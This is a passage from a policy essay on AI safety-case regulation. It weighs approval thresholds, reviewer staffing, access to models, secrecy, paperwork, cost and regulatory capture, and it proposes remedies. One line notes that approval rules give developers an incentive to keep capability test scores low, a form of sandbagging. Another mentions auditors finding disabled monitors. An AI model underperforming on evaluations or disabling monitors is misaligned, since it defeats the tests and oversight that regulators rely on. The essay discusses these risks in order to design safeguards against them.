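For now, the best rule is probably to require developers to submit a safety case for every covered model, and to wait for approval only if the model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. A model that is clearly too weak to do serious harm could go ahead while a reviewer reads its safety case. The model in the example is above its cyber threshold, so its developer would have to wait. This rule gives developers another reason to keep their test scores low, so someone else should run the tests that decide whether a model needs approval.

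### Where could the design fail?

Finding enough reviewers may be less of a problem than finding good ones. Suppose five developers each release three major models a year, and each model needs one review before internal use and another before release. At four person-months each, those 30 reviews would take ten people a full year. With three rounds of objections and answers per review, they would take 30 people. A review with full access would take longer than one based on a published paper, and auditors would be needed as well, but a government could afford this.

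Finding good people is harder. Wilkinson suggests that British and Australian offshore regulators have had somewhat higher quality, status and pay than their American counterparts, and treats this as part of why their safety case regimes work. In the United States, Ball says, officials dismissed the new head of the federal AI testing centre within days of hiring him, and much of its staff was under orders to stop work during a security crisis. A statute cannot make up for such staffing problems, so a country in this position should start with submission and the provisional review bodies that Buhl and colleagues suggest, which would advise before they had the power to decide.

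Good reviewers also need access to the models. Britain has one of the most experienced government testing bodies, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites September 2026 reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with Britain until American authorities had tested them. In May, before the European Commission's enforcement powers began, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* said European officials depended on companies to volunteer access. A legal right to test, like the one in the second clause, would help, though it might not settle a dispute between two governments.

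Secrecy restricts what the public can check. Barrett and colleagues recommend that when a developer withholds evidence, it should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The developer could publish most of the argument and many of the limits this way. It should keep a few limits private, since an attacker who knows that the developer closes an account after five attempts will stop at four. The developer should publish the reviewer's unanswered objections unless they would help an attacker, because it would most like to leave these out.

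Delay also does harm, since defenders have to wait for the model too. A reviewer who joins during training can raise the largest objections before the developer has planned a release date. Reviewers can also reject a poor safety case quickly. Barrett and colleagues spent much of their time reconstructing information that Google DeepMind hadn't published. With a closer working relationship, they could have sent the document back early and asked for what was missing.

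The design could also produce a lot of paperwork, because a developer might have to write a safety framework, a European model report, a Californian transparency report and a safety case with much of the same content. MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Regulators should therefore accept the same document for several purposes, and auditors should take measurements straight from the monitoring system so that nobody has to write them up. If an operating limit already covers a promise in the framework, one check should satisfy both.

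Even a lean version would be expensive. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review of Britain's offshore regime in which some companies questioned whether safety cases were worth their cost, and one or two suggested that it could become uneconomic to keep operating. The review also found good support for the claim that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, and some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers because they are richer than the operators of marginal oil fields, but it would become much stronger if the law extended to small companies.

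The industry could also capture the regulator, meaning that officials come to serve the companies they oversee. Reviewers will come from a small group of experts who have worked for the developers or hope to, and they will depend on the developers to explain new techniques. Large companies may also welcome requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that when Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned that this could be seen as "moat digging". Politicians can capture a regulator too, and might use approval to punish a company they dislike.

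Publishing the reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to see. A regulator could also rotate its staff between developers and send a random sample of safety cases to a second reviewer, without revealing what the first had concluded. These measures would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it. If a reviewer becomes too friendly with a developer, the operating limits still offer some protection, because an auditor can find a disabled monitor or an open connection without judging whether the model is safe.
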